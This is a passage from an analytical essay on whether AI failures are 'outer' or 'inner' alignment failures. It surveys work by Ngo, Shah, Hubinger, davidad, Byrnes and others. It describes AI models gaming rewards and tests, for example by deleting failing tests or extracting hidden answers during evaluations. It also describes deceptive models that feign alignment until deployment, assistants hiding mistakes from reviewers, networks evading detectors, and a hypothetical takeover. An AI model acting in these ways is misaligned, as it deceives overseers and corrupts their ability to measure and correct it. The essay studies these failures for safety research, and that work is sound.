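The trained agent goes to a corner of the maze because of a reward that someone chose after training. It isn't trying to make $L$ small, and it would go to the corner even if doing so taught it nothing. Similarly, a language model helping someone negotiate a salary isn't trying to minimize its pretraining loss.

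Turner's claim that inner alignment is anti-natural is about training a system until the base objective becomes its only final goal. Neither kind of system is trained this way, so neither refutes him. Both count against a broader version of his view, that an outside scoring rule can't direct a capable agent. The forward-backward agent becomes competent before it has any goal, then pursues whatever reward it is given. Its designers built in an input for the reward, so they didn't have to get a network to internalize one.

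A defender of the inner/outer split could answer that developers also train language models to follow instructions. The training reward is then roughly for doing what the prompt asks, and a model that does this has adopted that objective. By Hubinger's looser definition, this is a fair description of success. But a model whose goal was high ratings, or one that followed instructions only because doing so had always led to good results in training, would complete most of the same tasks. We can't tell which of these models we have from its ability to switch between tasks.

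Separating the task from the competence also doesn't make a good objective any less important. The forward-backward agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and it has no other values to restrain it if the reward is badly chosen. For example, if someone rewards it for making a kitchen look clean, nothing in $F$ or $B$ will make it prefer a kitchen that is actually clean.

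## Sorting the failures of current systems into outer and inner

When a model misbehaves, its developers have to decide what to fix. If training rewarded the bad behaviour, they can correct the rewards. If the rewards were right and the model still learned the wrong lesson, they need to change something else, such as the situations it trains on. Classifying a failure as outer or inner would be useful if it helped developers choose the right fix to try. It could help them choose even for systems like the maze and Sokoban agents, whose goals are hard to separate from the rest of the network.

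### Ngo's test

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo starts with a test that depends only on behaviour. Someone trains a policy until it gets high reward, then puts it in a test environment without training it further. Ngo distinguishes four possible results:

| What the policy does | Score on the original reward function | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves incompetently | Any | Failure of capabilities to generalize |
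| Behaves competently, as people want | Any | Aligned behaviour |
| Behaves competently, but not as people want | High | Outer alignment failure |
| Behaves competently, but not as people want | Low | Inner alignment failure |

An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. This is an outer failure because the agent got a high reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin got a low reward, so its failure is inner.

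*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo and colleagues, explains why incompetence needs its own category. An agent that fails because it predicts badly will probably improve with a better model of its environment, but better predictions may only help an agent with the wrong goal pursue it. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that competence is hard to define. It can't mean getting a high reward or doing what people want, because the agent in the bottom row counts as competent but does neither. Another reader suggested that a policy is competent if it does well on some reasonable reward function that people can imagine. Langosco and colleagues assumed something similar when they measured whether an agent had a goal.

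The test also requires a score for behaviour in the new environment. Scoring is easy when a Go program trained against other programs plays a person, because the rules still determine who wins. It is harder when a policy moves from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to a very different one. There may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward function, and the same behaviour may score high under one and low under another. Ngo grants that this blurs the distinction for the failures people should worry about most, where a policy stays competent in a very unfamiliar environment.

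He therefore suggests classifying failures by cause. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the policy's inductive biases. One could make this more precise by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. Suppose a coding model deletes failing tests in 20% of new tasks, and its training had rewarded 50 such deletions. If correcting those 50 rewards and retraining the model lowers the rate to 1%, the failure is clearly outer. If the rate only falls to 18%, and no reasonable change to the rewards does much better, the failure is mostly inner.

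This avoids asking what the reward would have been in situations that never came up in training, but it can classify the same failure as both outer and inner. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, closing the loopholes prevented the model's wider misalignment, which suggests that the rewards were the problem. Telling the model in the prompt that the hacks were allowed prevented most of it without any change to the rewards, which suggests that the problem was how the model generalized. Both are right, because the misalignment depended on both the rewards and how the model generalized from them.

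Ngo admits that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does. The boundary between outer and inner failures also moves as training methods improve. If developers learn to reward a network for its internal activity as well as its actions, they can prevent more failures by changing rewards, so more will count as outer. He sees this as an advantage, because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

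For systems that keep learning after deployment, he also counts a failure as outer if better feedback during deployment could have changed the policy's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe. He doesn't say whether "in time" means 10 updates or 100,000, because that depends on how quickly the system can do serious harm.

Ngo usually prefers to define misalignment by a policy's internal goals. He thinks the behavioural test is the easiest to connect with ordinary machine learning research, but that relying on it would focus too much attention on the failures of existing systems and too little on the failures of future systems with clearer goals.

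### Who is to blame for the training data

Even CoinRun is an inner failure only under some definitions. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth argued that when a system does as well as possible in training and then fails somewhere new, the failure is always outer. His example is evolution. Birth control pills didn't exist when natural selection shaped human desires, so wanting them didn't make our ancestors reproduce less. Wentworth calls this an outer failure, because reproducing well in the ancestral environment is a different objective from reproducing well today. He calls masturbation an inner failure, because it was always possible and presumably wasted some effort, but evolution didn't get rid of it.

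His general argument starts from the policy that would earn the most reward in training:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

Suppose training produces a policy that later does harm. If it was one of these best policies, the objective gave the highest score to a harmful policy, so outer alignment failed. Otherwise, the learning algorithm failed to find the best policy, and Wentworth counts only this case as a true inner failure. A system that deliberately behaves well until it leaves training is therefore an outer failure if its behaviour in training earned the highest possible reward.

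By this reasoning, the CoinRun agent's failure is an outer one, because going right earns full reward when every coin is on the right. Ngo objected that deployment always involves situations that were absent from training, so almost every problem would count as outer. Wentworth replied that a training procedure can be robust to the changes people care about without reproducing every situation in advance.

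Hubinger said he had meant the average in his definition of outer alignment to cover all the data the policy could encounter, including data outside training. Under that definition, the CoinRun failure becomes an inner one, because going right is no longer one of the best policies. The agent in the later CoinRun study reached 59% of randomly placed coins, so at 10 points a coin it would earn about 6 points per level, while a competent coin-seeker could earn nearly 10.

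After the discussion, Wentworth concluded that Ngo and Hubinger were using "inner" for errors of generalization, whether or not the system contained an optimizer. He thought their categories were reasonable but the names misleading. The dispute was partly about words, but it also shows that two labels are too few, because getting a good policy this way requires a reward that describes what designers want, training that carries over to new situations, and an algorithm that finds a policy that scores well enough on that reward. Langosco and colleagues improved their CoinRun agent by moving the coin in a few training levels, without changing the reward function or the learning algorithm. People who consider the training data part of the objective will therefore call the failure outer, while everyone else will call it inner.

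### Shah's quiz

Rohin Shah tested how consistently researchers apply the labels (*Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused*, January 2023). He gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a story about an AI that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Human programmers merge the useful ones, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. The programmers judge every request correctly during training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where captive people spend all day merging useless changes.

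Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. Shah then added that the AI had known it was in training and had written useful code to win the programmers' trust while already planning to take over the world. Almost everyone called this version inner misalignment. But the second story only adds a detail to the first, so anyone who is sure that the second is inner misalignment should have called the first either inner or ambiguous.

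Shah shows that a consistent rule can still give almost any answer, depending on how one fills in its details:

| Rule | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| The objective was useful code, as judged by a programmer | Inner | Inner |
| The objective was a high chance that a programmer merges the request | Outer | Outer |
| Feedback is good if it rewards only good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Feedback is good if it rewards only good outputs chosen for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

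The top two rules compare the designers' objective with the AI's behaviour. To apply them, someone must decide what the programmers' reward "would have" been on the farms, where nobody was training the AI. One commenter thought people could often find this out by asking the human raters or running the reward model. The commenter's larger objection was that a reward the AI never received had no influence on it, so it is a strange basis for classifying what the AI did.

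The bottom two rules sort failures by whether the feedback the AI actually received was good. Shah prefers this approach because it is more closely tied to remedies. Developers can improve bad feedback, and if the feedback was good, they can vary the training data or change how the system generalizes. But they still need to decide what good feedback is. If they expect good feedback to detect deception, working out what the AI is thinking becomes part of outer alignment, though many people would call that an inner problem.

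Shah suspects that people are responding to how someone describes a failure. They call it "outer" if the description focuses on the training process and "inner" if it focuses on the AI's thoughts. Most misalignment involves both, so this way of labeling can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. He adds that the researchers changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed the quiz, so they may be less confused when they have time to think.

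A commenter defended using the terms for training that rewards only outward behaviour. The commenter argued that both stories are inner failures because the AI was never rewarded for doing something its designers didn't want. Shah accepted that this is a consistent definition. He objected that real failures will usually be mixtures, and that the definition doesn't specify how many pieces of bad feedback make a failure outer.

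He concludes that people should use the two terms to structure plans, if at all, and shouldn't try to classify every failure. He still considers CoastRunners and CoinRun clear cases. In both games, a program calculates the reward, so people agree on what the reward would be in a new situation. Language model developers rarely have such a reward for everything their customers ask.

### A model that deletes the tests

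Suppose a customer gives a coding model a program that fails some of its tests and asks the model to make all the tests pass. The model deletes the failing tests. Many people would call this reward hacking, and some would also call it an outer alignment failure.

Steven Byrnes has objected to the first label, reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that whoever set up the reward didn't want. The customer isn't training the model, so there is no reward to hack. The model may have picked up the habit by hacking rewards during training, but deleting a customer's tests doesn't prove that.

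One could say instead that the model gamed its specification, but that depends on what the specification is. If it is the customer's request to debug some code, deleting the tests arguably satisfies the wording but defeats its purpose. If the customer also tells the model not to cheat, as in Byrnes's hypothetical example, a model that deletes the tests has disobeyed the request rather than found a loophole in it. If the specification is the reward function from training, the customer's wording doesn't change it, although the wording may affect what the model does.

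Ngo's behavioural test depends on that reward function. If the reward function only checked that no test failed, deleting the tests would have scored well, and the failure is outer. If it ran the code against a separate set of tests that the model couldn't touch, the deletion would have scored badly, and the failure is inner. The customer sees the same deleted tests in both cases, and can't tell from them which kind of failure it was.

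Applying the causal test requires knowing what happened in training. Byrnes describes two possibilities. The model may have got some training problems "right" by cheating, so that the rewards taught it to cheat. Or its training may have prevented cheating but pushed it to pursue results ruthlessly, and it began to cheat when it met tasks where cheating was possible. The failure is outer in the first case and inner in the second. The experiment with perfect labels makes the second at least plausible, because GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat more often from honest solutions alone. Customers can't check which happened, but developers can look for cheating in their training records, and Anthropic attributed a similar habit in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during training.

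Dividing the responsibility in advance, as *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes, would settle the label only by convention.

### Three scores for one model

Cheating has also become a problem in measuring what AI systems can do. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

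METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
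|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

To see why the estimates diverge, suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 50% of attempts, cheats in 30% and fails in 20%. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 50%, so this length is the model's time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, the rate is 50 out of 70, or about 71%. Under the last two methods, the model succeeds more than half the time at this length, so its horizon is longer. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

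METR didn't use these scores to train the model, but they show how Ngo's behavioural test would work if it had. The model's cheating would be an outer failure if the reward function counted it as success, and an inner failure if the reward function counted it as failure. If cheating didn't affect the reward, the test couldn't classify it as either.

The causal test doesn't help much either, because METR's post doesn't explain how the model learned to cheat. METR says the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may depend on how the evaluation was set up rather than on a stable goal. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

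METR described the problem without calling it an outer or inner failure. It needed to know which strategies the task allowed and whether the model had used a forbidden one. That is enough to decide whether to trust a test result. OpenAI would need to know more to stop the cheating, but it would learn more from its training records than from choosing between the two labels.

### Whether the models care about the scorer

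Cheating on a test looks like the behavior Turner feared from agents that want high scores, though he had expected such agents to be rare. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) judged that the OpenAI agents behind the July incident at the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand the evaluation's scorer.

This counts against a casual version of Turner's view, in which capable agents care little about how people grade them. It doesn't count against the narrower claim about complete inner alignment in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, because an agent can care a lot about a scorer without having a high score as its only final goal.

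Several explanations fit the behaviour. The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake. They may have wanted to complete the task, and studied the scorer because completing the task meant satisfying it. Or training may have strengthened a habit of looking for checks and ways around them, because this had often led to reward. In the last case, the agents might investigate a scorer without any lasting desire for a high score.

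To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where an agent has to choose between a good score and some other aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tracks how often OpenAI models reason about the test they are in, which it calls metagaming, and how often they recognize a test of their preferences and then answer against the stated grader. Across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, metagaming became more common, but openly choosing against the grader stayed rare. GPT-5.5 chose against the grader markedly more often, though only when the relevant information was in the user's prompt, and it metagamed no more than a late version of o3. So a model that often reasons about tests doesn't necessarily give the answer the grader would reward. o3 may rarely choose against the grader because it cares about the grader, or because it is simply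 following the prompt.

A model's written reasoning may provide a further clue. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a user claims to be one of the model's graders, and a second model separately records whether the reasoning before the answer mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or expresses suspicion of a test. Only giving the grader as a reason would suggest that the model cares what the grader thinks, and even that is uncertain, because the written reasoning may not determine the answer.

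GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that the model will sometimes take a passing score without doing the work. Under Turner's definition, a reward optimizer must also reliably choose the score over completing the task. METR's results don't show which the model would choose if it could have either an honest solution or a high score, but not both. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to please reward models is still better evidence that a general interest in graders can arise, but the newer cases make it more plausible that ordinary training produces something similar.

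It is also unclear whether an agent's interest in the scorer counts as an outer or inner failure. If an agent fools the scorer to raise its score, the failure is outer if the objective was the score, since the agent is pursuing it faithfully, but inner if the objective was to solve the task, since the agent has learned the wrong goal. Ngo puts reward tampering in its own category because neither label seems right to him. He expects few agents to learn bad goals this way, since tampering is complicated enough that an agent would probably try it only if it was already misaligned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, which would make it an inner failure.

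### Why some researchers keep the terms

Hubinger still organizes his thinking around the two problems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic. He describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check. These descriptions don't require a model to adopt its loss function as a goal, so they avoid much of Turner's criticism.

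He used them to say which difficulties had already appeared. He thought people hadn't really faced the outer problem, because they could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of their actions. They had faced the inner problem, for example in models that pretended to share their developers' aims, but only in an easy form, because the models were bad at hiding it. He expected more capable models to hide it better. METR has a similar worry. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

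Hubinger also divides the inner problem by where the misalignment comes from. In early 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would cause a catastrophic problem. He has since lowered that to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character the model learned from its pretraining text. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such tasks reward gaining resources and influence. He thought developers had done little such training so far.

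This use of the terms holds up fairly well under Shah's quiz. Hubinger uses them to plan research, and the two problems need different work. Better ways to supervise AI systems would help with the outer problem, while tools for seeing a model's reasons would help with the inner one. The work still overlaps, since a supervisor who can see a model's reasons can give it better feedback.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a related pair of terms. It attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one. The second description suits CoinRun well, because one doesn't need to ask what the reward would have been elsewhere to see that the training levels left the goal open.

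Sorting a failure into outer or inner still requires knowing what happened in training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, competently answered questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture that this was goal misgeneralization and not a mistake in the rewards. If raters had often rewarded such answers, it would be specification gaming instead.

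But DeepMind's terms make it easier to accept that a failure can be both. Its paper gives an example, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also notes the overlap. Suppose correcting the 50 rewarded deletions lowers the coding model's rate from 20% to 10%. The developers have fixed some specification gaming, and they can look for more bad rewards or train on more varied tasks to deal with the rest, without having to decide which of the two the original failure was.

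## Other ways to divide the problem

People who stop sorting failures into outer and inner still need some way to share out the work, because "align the AI" is too big a task to give to one team. Several researchers have proposed other divisions, most of which don't assume that a trained system adopts its training objective. A natural division would meet four conditions:

- People can work on each part separately.
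- Solving all the parts solves the whole problem.
- Each part matches something real in the training process or in the trained agent.
- People can test whether they have solved a part before they rely on it.

One can always make the parts of a problem add up to the whole by including a part for whatever is left over. For example, someone could divide bridge-building into drawing a bridge and making sure it stands up, but nobody can draw a bridge properly without doing most of the work of making sure it stands up. The outer/inner split, as Hubinger defined it in 2021, also adds up by definition. If a model that optimized the loss would be desirable, and training produces a model that optimizes the loss, the result is desirable. The split has trouble with the other conditions, because a trained agent may contain no single objective for the inner part to be about.

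### An assistant that should report its mistakes

The proposals are easier to compare with an invented example, in which a company wants an AI assistant to keep its accounts. The assistant sometimes makes a mistake, such as entering an invoice twice, and sometimes notices afterwards. The developers want it to tell the user about every mistake it notices, even if nobody would otherwise find out.

In training, human reviewers check the assistant's work, but they miss some mistakes. Suppose the assistant loses 2 points for a mistake it reports and 10 points for one that it hides and the reviewers find. If they find a hidden mistake with probability $q$, hiding it costs $10q$ points on average, so hiding scores better than reporting whenever

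$$10q < 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < 0.2$$

If reviewers find 60% of duplicate invoices, the assistant scores better by reporting them. If they find only 5% of the wrong exchange rates buried in formulas, hiding one loses the assistant half a point on average, so it scores better by staying silent. Dropping the 2-point penalty for reported mistakes would remove the reason to hide them, but also the reason to avoid them, because an assistant that reported everything could work carelessly without losing points.

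### Choose the values, then find the training

Hubinger's training stories include the outer/inner split as a special case, in which developers hope to get a model that optimizes the loss. In Turner's alternative, developers choose the values they want an AI to have, then look for training that produces them. They judge a reward by what the AI learns from it, so it doesn't matter whether an agent could safely maximize that reward.

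For the bookkeeping assistant, the developers might want a model that reports mistakes because it cares whether people rely on false figures. A model that reports them for fear of discovery would behave the same way in front of good reviewers, so the developers need a reason to expect training to produce the first kind. They might plant mistakes in the assistant's work, so that reviewers know about all of them, and reward the assistant for each one it reports, however well hidden. They might also use recontextualization, which here means training the assistant on its honest reports with the prompt changed to one that allows it to keep quiet.

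Writing the plan down this way shows its weakest step, which is that planted mistakes might teach the assistant to report only mistakes that look planted. Ruling this out requires predicting how the network will generalize, and nobody can yet do that reliably. Azarbal and her collaborator had to run their experiment to learn that honest solutions could make GPT-4o-mini cheat more often. The main objection to Turner's version is that it replaces the question of how to make an AI adopt an objective with the question of which training leads to which values, which also has no general answer.

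In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the model's psychology much as one would about a person's, and adding good examples of AI characters to the training data. On this account, developers should ask what sort of person would behave in the way they are rewarding. For example, someone who admits an error that nobody would have found is a different sort of person from someone who admits one the day before an audit. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their results, that models associate cheating with being untrustworthy. The persona account indicates which way a change in training should push the assistant, but not how far, or whether the character will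 persist in unfamiliar situations.

The parts of this division at least correspond to real things, since developers choose the training and the trained model ends up with some dispositions. But they are harder to work on separately, because a list of ideal values is of little use if no known training produces them. Whoever chooses the values therefore has to know what training can do.

### A score for whole policies

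*Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022) divides the problem into two parts without referring to the agent's goals. The first part, reward specification, is to find a function $J$ that scores whole policies, such that every policy with a nearly perfect score is desirable. The second, adequate policy learning, is to find a policy that scores nearly perfectly. Davidad thinks John Wentworth deserves the credit for this division.

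If $J^*$ is the best possible score, the argument that this is enough takes one line:

$$\Big[\text{every } \pi \text{ with } J^* - J(\pi) < \varepsilon \text{ is safe}\Big] \;\text{and}\; \Pr\big(J^* - J(\pi) < \varepsilon\big) > p \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr(\pi \text{ is safe}) > p$$

The probabilities are over the policies that training might produce. Every nearly perfect policy is safe, so training produces a safe policy at least as often as it produces a nearly perfect one. If more than 97% of runs produce a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then more than 97% of runs produce a safe policy.

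In davidad's view, inner alignment in Christiano's sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A faithful computer copy of a decent person's brain could be safe even though it would contain searches for many different goals, and an AI that was sincerely trying to help could still destroy the atmosphere's oxygen because it forgot that people need to breathe. He keeps the idea of a mesa-optimizer only to explain why it is so hard to learn an adequate policy. Training measures a policy's score on a sample of situations, and a capable policy that scores well on the sample may pursue something else very effectively outside it.

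The implication depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Suppose $J$ is the assistant's average score over all situations, where an account scores 1 if it ends up correct or carries a warning and 0 if it contains a hidden error. An assistant that hides one serious error in every 1,000 situations scores 0.999, so the developers need an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.001 to exclude it. They could instead score each policy by its worst result. An assistant that ever hides an error would then score 0, and almost any $\varepsilon$ would exclude it, but a policy that never fails is much harder to find. davidad allows either kind of score.

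The example also has to change slightly to fit this scheme. The developers wanted the assistant to report every mistake it notices, but noticing happens inside the network. davidad distrusts safety checks that depend on how a network encodes its policy, because the search for a policy can find the same bad behaviour in a form the check doesn't detect. If $J$ scores only what the assistant does, an error the assistant concealed gets the same score as one it never saw. The developers would have to make the stricter demand that the assistant's accounts never contain an error without a warning.

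### What the scoring function has to contain

The alignment researcher Erik Jenner asked in the comments whether $J$ accounts for everything a policy would do, including in situations that never come up in training. If so, he said, reward specification has to detect deception, and all the problems usually classed as inner alignment become problems of designing the scoring function. If $J$ covered only a sample of situations, he couldn't see how a high score would prove that a policy was safe.

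davidad answered that $J$ does cover every situation but needs no special method for detecting deception. A deceptive policy that is dangerous must do something bad somewhere, and $J$ only has to recognize the bad thing. Reward specification also only has to define $J$. Calculating it, or proving that a policy's score is high enough, belongs to adequate policy learning, and he expects that to be extremely hard. He hopes to use methods such as model checking, in which a program checks a system against a formal description of the situations it could reach.

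He acknowledged that this description has to be realistic, and Jenner thought that requirement reintroduced the risk of deception. If the model of the world differs detectably from the real world, a policy could behave perfectly wherever the model applies and destroy the world once it notices the difference. Jenner considered it hopeless to describe the environment well enough to prevent this. davidad replied that a 1% error in the model should add only about a 1% chance of failure, though he wasn't sure of the exact theorem.

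The theorem exists in a simple form. For a given policy, let $P(C)$ be the real probability of a catastrophe and $Q(C)$ its probability in the model. Let $d$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the real world and the model in the probability of any event. Then

$$P(C) \le Q(C) + d$$

But $d$ covers the policy's whole history, and small errors accumulate. If the model can be off by 0.1% at each step, $d$ can reach $1 - 0.999^T$ after $T$ steps, which is 1% after 10 steps and 63% after 1,000. The bound also has to hold for the policy that training finds, and that policy may lead to the situations that the model describes badly. davidad suggests working with a set of possible models and planning for the worst of them, so that only one member of the set has to be close to reality.

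Turner made a different objection, that it was extremely probable that some policies would do bad things while $J$ rated them as fine. He was repeating his argument against robust grading, and he disputed the premise that every nearly perfect policy is safe, not the reasoning from it. davidad agreed that most scoring functions would have this flaw, but he hopes that people can find concepts that reliably identify at least the worst outcomes within a formal model of the world.

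Jenner's objection is a stronger reason to doubt that the scheme divides the work well. The implication is valid, and one person could define $J$ while another worked on proofs, but the definition has to include a realistic model of the world and correctly specify what is bad in it. Financial accounts are a favourable case because a program can check that the columns add up, but it can't check whether anyone did the work described on an invoice unless the model includes the people who would have done it. Jenner is more hopeful about less formal methods. He thinks an imperfect detector of deception could still push training towards an honest policy, even if it couldn't rule out every dishonest one.

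### Many small requirements

A newer proposal gives up on finding one score that captures everything. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, start from PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), a theory of when success on a sample of examples carries over to new ones. They extend it from examples to requirements. Each requirement, which they call a proxy, consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $D$ of situations where the requirement matters, and the highest acceptable loss $\tau$. The designers choose a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ over requirements, and the aim is to find a model $h$ that violates as few of them as possible:

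$$\min_h \; \Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h, x)] > \tau \,\Big]$$

They explain the thresholds with self-driving cars. A car trained to imitate human drivers can lower its average loss by predicting more exactly where people drive on a wide road, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If ordinary driving and avoiding hazards are separate requirements, improving ordinary driving past its threshold can't make up for hitting something.

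The bookkeeping assistant could have several requirements, such as one for duplicate invoices, another for wrong exchange rates, and another for errors it discovers after the user has gone home. Each might allow it to hide at most 2% of its mistakes. The developers would train it on some of these requirements and test it on the rest. An assistant that has only learned which mistakes the reviewers look for should do badly on the requirements it hasn't seen.

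The strongest results are about testing a finished model. In one procedure, developers draw new requirements at random, try the model on a few examples of each, and accept it only if it passes them all. If they want 95% confidence that the test would reject a model that violates more than 5% of requirements by a margin of 0.1 or more, testing 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total, is enough. Thirty-five examples reveal a violation that large at least half the time, so each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing such a model, and the chance that it survives 120 draws is below 5%.

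A margin of 0.1 is loose for this assistant. With a threshold of 2%, the guarantee would still allow it to hide up to 12% of its mistakes under every requirement. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the examples needed per requirement to 3,466 and the total to about 416,000. The guarantee also permits larger violations of up to 5% of requirements, which might include the most important ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a model's performance on its training requirements and on the whole population. They prove that no method can do this with substantially fewer examples or requirements in the worst case.

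To train a model that meets all its training requirements, they propose proxy-boosting. It starts with equal weights on the requirements and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimize the weighted average loss.
2. Test it on fresh examples of every requirement.
3. Increase the weight of requirements that it violates, relative to those it satisfies.

The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time someone uses it. The guarantee assumes that some single model could satisfy every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training finds a model almost as good as the best one for the current weights. If these assumptions leave a usable margin of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 25,000 rounds for 120 training requirements and 95% confidence, because each round changes the weights very little. For example, if two requirements have equal weight and one is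 0.2 over its threshold while the other is 0.1 under, one round raises the violated requirement's share only from 50% to 50.4%. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice. The guarantee also covers only the average over all the models, so one of them could hide every mistake it makes if the others are honest enough.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that they have no general result on how many training requirements a model needs before it will satisfy new ones, and that all their guarantees depend on the chosen distribution of requirements. They suggest that an AI could write the requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the model it is meant to test.

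The proposal's main weakness is the choice of distribution. If nobody thinks to include a requirement about errors that make the assistant itself look unreliable, testing will not cover it. Developers also have to know about the mistakes to measure the loss, and if the assistant can tell a test from real work, the certificate will only describe its behaviour in tests. Even so, the proposal makes a vague worry measurable by replacing the question "Has the model learned what we meant or only what we checked?" with a comparison between two sets of requirements.

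### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The reviewers in the bookkeeping example all reward or penalize only what they can see, which Byrnes thinks is a mistake. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all the rewards in the research literature are of this kind, and he expects them eventually to produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible. The assistant that hides a wrong exchange rate takes a first step toward this when it learns that breaking the rules is fine if nobody catches it. Sufficiently broad training could turn that lesson into a general policy.

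Byrnes asks why people often behave differently. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button. Pressing it would vaporize a planet of happy aliens he will never meet and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would immediately feel bad. On his account, the brain rewards and penalizes thoughts as well as actions. It learns to recognize other people from situations where they are physically present. When nobody is there, it stops updating this detector but keeps using it, so a person doesn't gradually learn that harming an absent friend brings no penalty. People also get a small reward from imagining how they would look to someone they admire. This could lead an accountant to admit an error that no auditor would find.

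Developers could use a similar reward for the assistant, with a detector that checks its internal activity for signs that it believes it has made a mistake. They would penalize the assistant if it stayed silent when the detector found such signs. They could train the detector only on planted mistakes, where they know the truth, and leave it unchanged during the rest of training.

Byrnes says the outer/inner split assumes behaviorist rewards and is not very useful without them. This makes sense if we apply the split to the assistant. Outer alignment is about whether the reward favours the right behaviour, and inner alignment is about what the network learned from the reward. But a reward that depends on the network's thoughts changes as the network learns, so nobody can settle whether the reward is right before looking at what the network has learned.

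He also distinguishes between wanting a future state of the world and wanting something about the path to it. An assistant that wants users to end up with correct accounts might conceal an error today and quietly fix it next week, but one that wants to keep users informed can't conceal it. He proposes an AI that judges each plan by both kinds of standard, such as how many paperclips the plan produces and whether people remain in control throughout.

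Byrnes also describes two opposite ways training can go wrong. If training continues to fit an AI's desires to its reward function, the AI may learn to exploit every error in that function. In his example, an AI that needs positive human feedback kidnaps people's families to get it. If training stops adjusting the desires early, the AI has less chance to learn such exploits, but what it wants depends on accidents of early training and on how it extends half-formed ideas to new cases. The assistant might then never learn which mistakes reviewers miss, but only because it hadn't learned enough, and it might not know what counts as a mistake either. Byrnes thinks halting all updates at some point is too crude, and he has no solution.

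This is more a research programme than a division. Byrnes presents five overlapping "frames" that he says he can't yet combine into one account. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says that nobody knows the right reward function for a powerful agent, and that if none exists, it would be good to know that. Rewarding thoughts creates a further problem, because training against a detector rewards the network for representing its mistakes in a form the detector can't read. Freezing the detector keeps it from learning the wrong things, but the network can still shift to representations the detector doesn't recognize.

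### Which motives training selects

Turner's version needs a way to predict which values training will produce. In December 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offered one. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains more concretely that training favours patterns of thought that lead to the behaviour it selects, so one can predict an AI's motives by asking which patterns would contribute most to their own selection.

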